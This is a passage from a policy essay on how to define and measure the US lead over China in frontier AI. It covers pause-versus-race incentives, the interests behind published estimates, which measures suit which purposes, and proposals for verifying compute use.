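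*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) compares pausing with a race that carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In its model, near-equal states race if they fear the rival's victory more than the catastrophe. Moderate uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence makes a pause benefit both states under a wider range of conditions, because neither can count on winning. This supports caution only indirectly, since the uncertainty is about the technology and not about who is ahead. Under some conditions, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

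*Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that lasting uncertainty pushes rivals towards cooperation because neither can be confident of victory. An obvious lead could be dangerous even for the leader, because a state that became sure it was losing might take extreme measures, possibly nuclear ones. Bauschard similarly cites a 2025 warning that China might act against Taiwan if it believed American companies were close to human-level AI.

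Ambiguity about the lead therefore does not always favor racing, though the two historical cases show that it can. For a country acting alone, it is a reason to keep a pause short, because the true lead may be at the low end of the range. It is also a reason to prefer an agreement, because if both sides slow down, the size of the lead matters less than whether the other side is complying.

### Who gains from which answer

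Many people and organizations that publish estimates of the lead would benefit from a particular answer. In 2025 Nvidia announced a $5.5 billion write-down after the government began requiring licenses for some of its sales to China. *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* (Dyos, 2025) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called export controls "a failure" the following month, an argument that a tiny American lead would support.

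AI developers have several reasons to describe China as close behind. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that tighter controls would hold back. Transformer recounts a New Yorker report that Sam Altman sought billions of dollars in government money for OpenAI in 2017 by telling intelligence officials that it had to match an "AGI Manhattan Project" in China. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and Scale won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. Chinese developers gain customers and prestige by appearing to match American ones. According to CFR, Moonshot described Kimi K3 as comparable to the best American models.

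Governments prefer different estimates of the lead on different occasions. A large lead helps in negotiations, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that the United States could hold useful talks with China "because we are in the lead". A small lead is more useful for requesting money, and the Pentagon's requested AI budget more than doubled between 2021 and 2024 amid warnings about China. Beijing can present a narrowing gap as progress toward its public goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. CAISI would benefit if Congress thought the race was close enough to need constant measurement, and IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year.

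The press and the critics of racing also have interests. In July 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that new models from Moonshot and Alibaba had apparently cut the lead from months to weeks. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) discloses that Alibaba owns the newspaper. Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for research that shaped Biden's chip policy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* was co-written by two people who work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe.

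A commercial motive does not show that an estimate is wrong. Huang and Anthropic both had a commercial reason to call the lead small, but there was some evidence for Anthropic's claim and less for Huang's. In December 2025, a month after Huang's "nanoseconds" remark, Epoch AI's data put the lag at about eight months. Anthropic's warning came in the same week as the release of Kimi K3, which was four to six months behind, compared with an average of seven since 2023. An estimate that goes against its publisher's interest deserves extra weight. DeepSeek, for example, admitted that V4 trailed by three to six months, although CAISI's tests suggested that the lag was longer than that.

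### What the lead is for

Some of the ambiguity disappears once a government says what it wants the lead for. The table gives a suitable measure for each purpose.

| Purpose | Measure that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Military advantage | Systems in service, and how fast armed forces adopt new ones |
| Cyber defense | Lag at hacking, counted until attackers can get a comparable model |
| Economic deployment | Adoption, revenue and productivity |
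| Time for safety work | Forward lag in dangerous capabilities, including unreleased models |
| Bargaining power | What each side would lose without a deal, and what each believes about the lead |

A few months' lead in models matters little for most military purposes. The Cipher Brief points out that armed forces take years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage. Bauschard would ask whether a capability works reliably, can be used at scale, defeats the other side's countermeasures and will last beyond the next model release. Hacking is a partial exception, because a country can use a new model for it without building a factory or retraining an army.

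A lag measured in months is most useful for cyber defense. IFP expected Chinese organizations to have a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, which left about four months to prepare. It also estimated that AI's hacking capabilities double about every five months. At that rate, an eight-month lag is a threefold difference in capability, and a four-month lag a 1.7-fold difference.

Frontier test scores matter less for economic deployment. Klaassen and McDonald report that China uses more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined and has 18 fully automated port terminals, with 27 more under construction. They also cite surveys in which 72% of people in China trust AI, compared with 32% in the United States. But the robots and ports are mostly evidence of a lead in industrial automation, and weaker evidence about the use of general-purpose models, which are the subject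 of most lead estimates.

The bargaining power a lead provides depends partly on how large each side believes the lead is. If Chinese officials think the gap is two months, an American offer to give up an eight-month lead will look less generous to them than to the Americans making it. Control over chips may give the United States more to bargain with, since China can check for itself how many chips it cannot buy.

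### Whether there is a race to lead

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, reject the idea that either country can win. They argue that AI development has no finish line because capabilities keep accumulating. Knowledge also leaks so fast that the leader's advances help its competitors advance. OpenAI revealed little about how it built its first reasoning model, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek followed with R1 four months later. Abiri likewise thinks that the case for sacrificing regulation depends on the false assumption that a lead will last.

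Critics also argue that talk of a race helps create one. Arbel and Tokson think each country's investment looks like a threat to the other, which then invests more. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar case but concedes that a state may have reason to race if its rival is already racing. Transformer says the Chinese government has made no concerted move to pool the country's compute, which the publication considers necessary for any serious state-led attempt to reach human-level AI.

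These are good arguments against the idea of a final victory, but they don't show that the lead is an illusion. Chinese models have trailed American ones since 2023, even though most advances spread within months. The leaders replaced each advantage they lost with another. Arbel and Tokson accept that countries have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process for making the most advanced chips. The American lead in compute depends on that process.

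They also accept that AI able to improve itself could make a lead last, but they expect diminishing returns to AI research. This is the most uncertain part of their case, because the evidence on those returns is mixed. A temporary lead can still be useful, for example by allowing four months to fix security flaws, even if the race never ends.

### What a usable definition would specify

A usable figure for the lead would include the parties compared, the capability, the unit, the date, the margin of error and who checked it. An invented example might read, "On 1 December 2026, the best model held by any Chinese developer, released or not, was as good at attacking simulated networks as the best American model had been four to eight months earlier (90% confidence). Two governments ran the tests separately." A policy based on this figure would also need a trigger, such as a rule that a pause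 ends when the upper end of the range falls below three months.

Existing proposals would supply much of this information. IFP recommends everything in the table except the compute audits, which Larsen and Dean proposed.

| Element | Proposal that would help to supply it |
|---|---|
| Parties | Developers disclose how far internal models exceed public ones, and intelligence agencies study Chinese developers |
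| Capability | CAISI sets thresholds for specific risks from automated AI research |
| Unit | Developers report progress in effective compute, and auditors check how they divide their chips |
| Date | CAISI places staff inside American companies to follow new models as they appear |
| Range of error | CAISI grows to at least 184 staff and pays outside evaluators |
| Verification | A consortium develops ways to check how data centers use their chips, and a registry tracks chip sales |

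IFP considers "pacing" too vague to be a policy without such thresholds. Its consortium would work on devices that infer what a data center is doing from its power use, and on automatic checks that rerun a small sample of the center's work. IFP counts barely 50 people worldwide who work on this technology. Until it is ready, governments would have to rely on satellite images, infrared sensors and spies to find undeclared data centers.

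Most of these measures would inform only the American government, and China has no reason to accept CAISI's assessment of the lead. IFP therefore suggests using the two countries' new AI talks to discuss shared verification methods. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* proposes arrangements that would let each side confirm the other's limits without learning its secrets. The model by Emery-Xu and colleagues suggests another advantage of this approach, since two close rivals could check compliance without publishing exactly how close they are.

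None of these proposals directly measures how much Chinese developers would slow down if American developers did.
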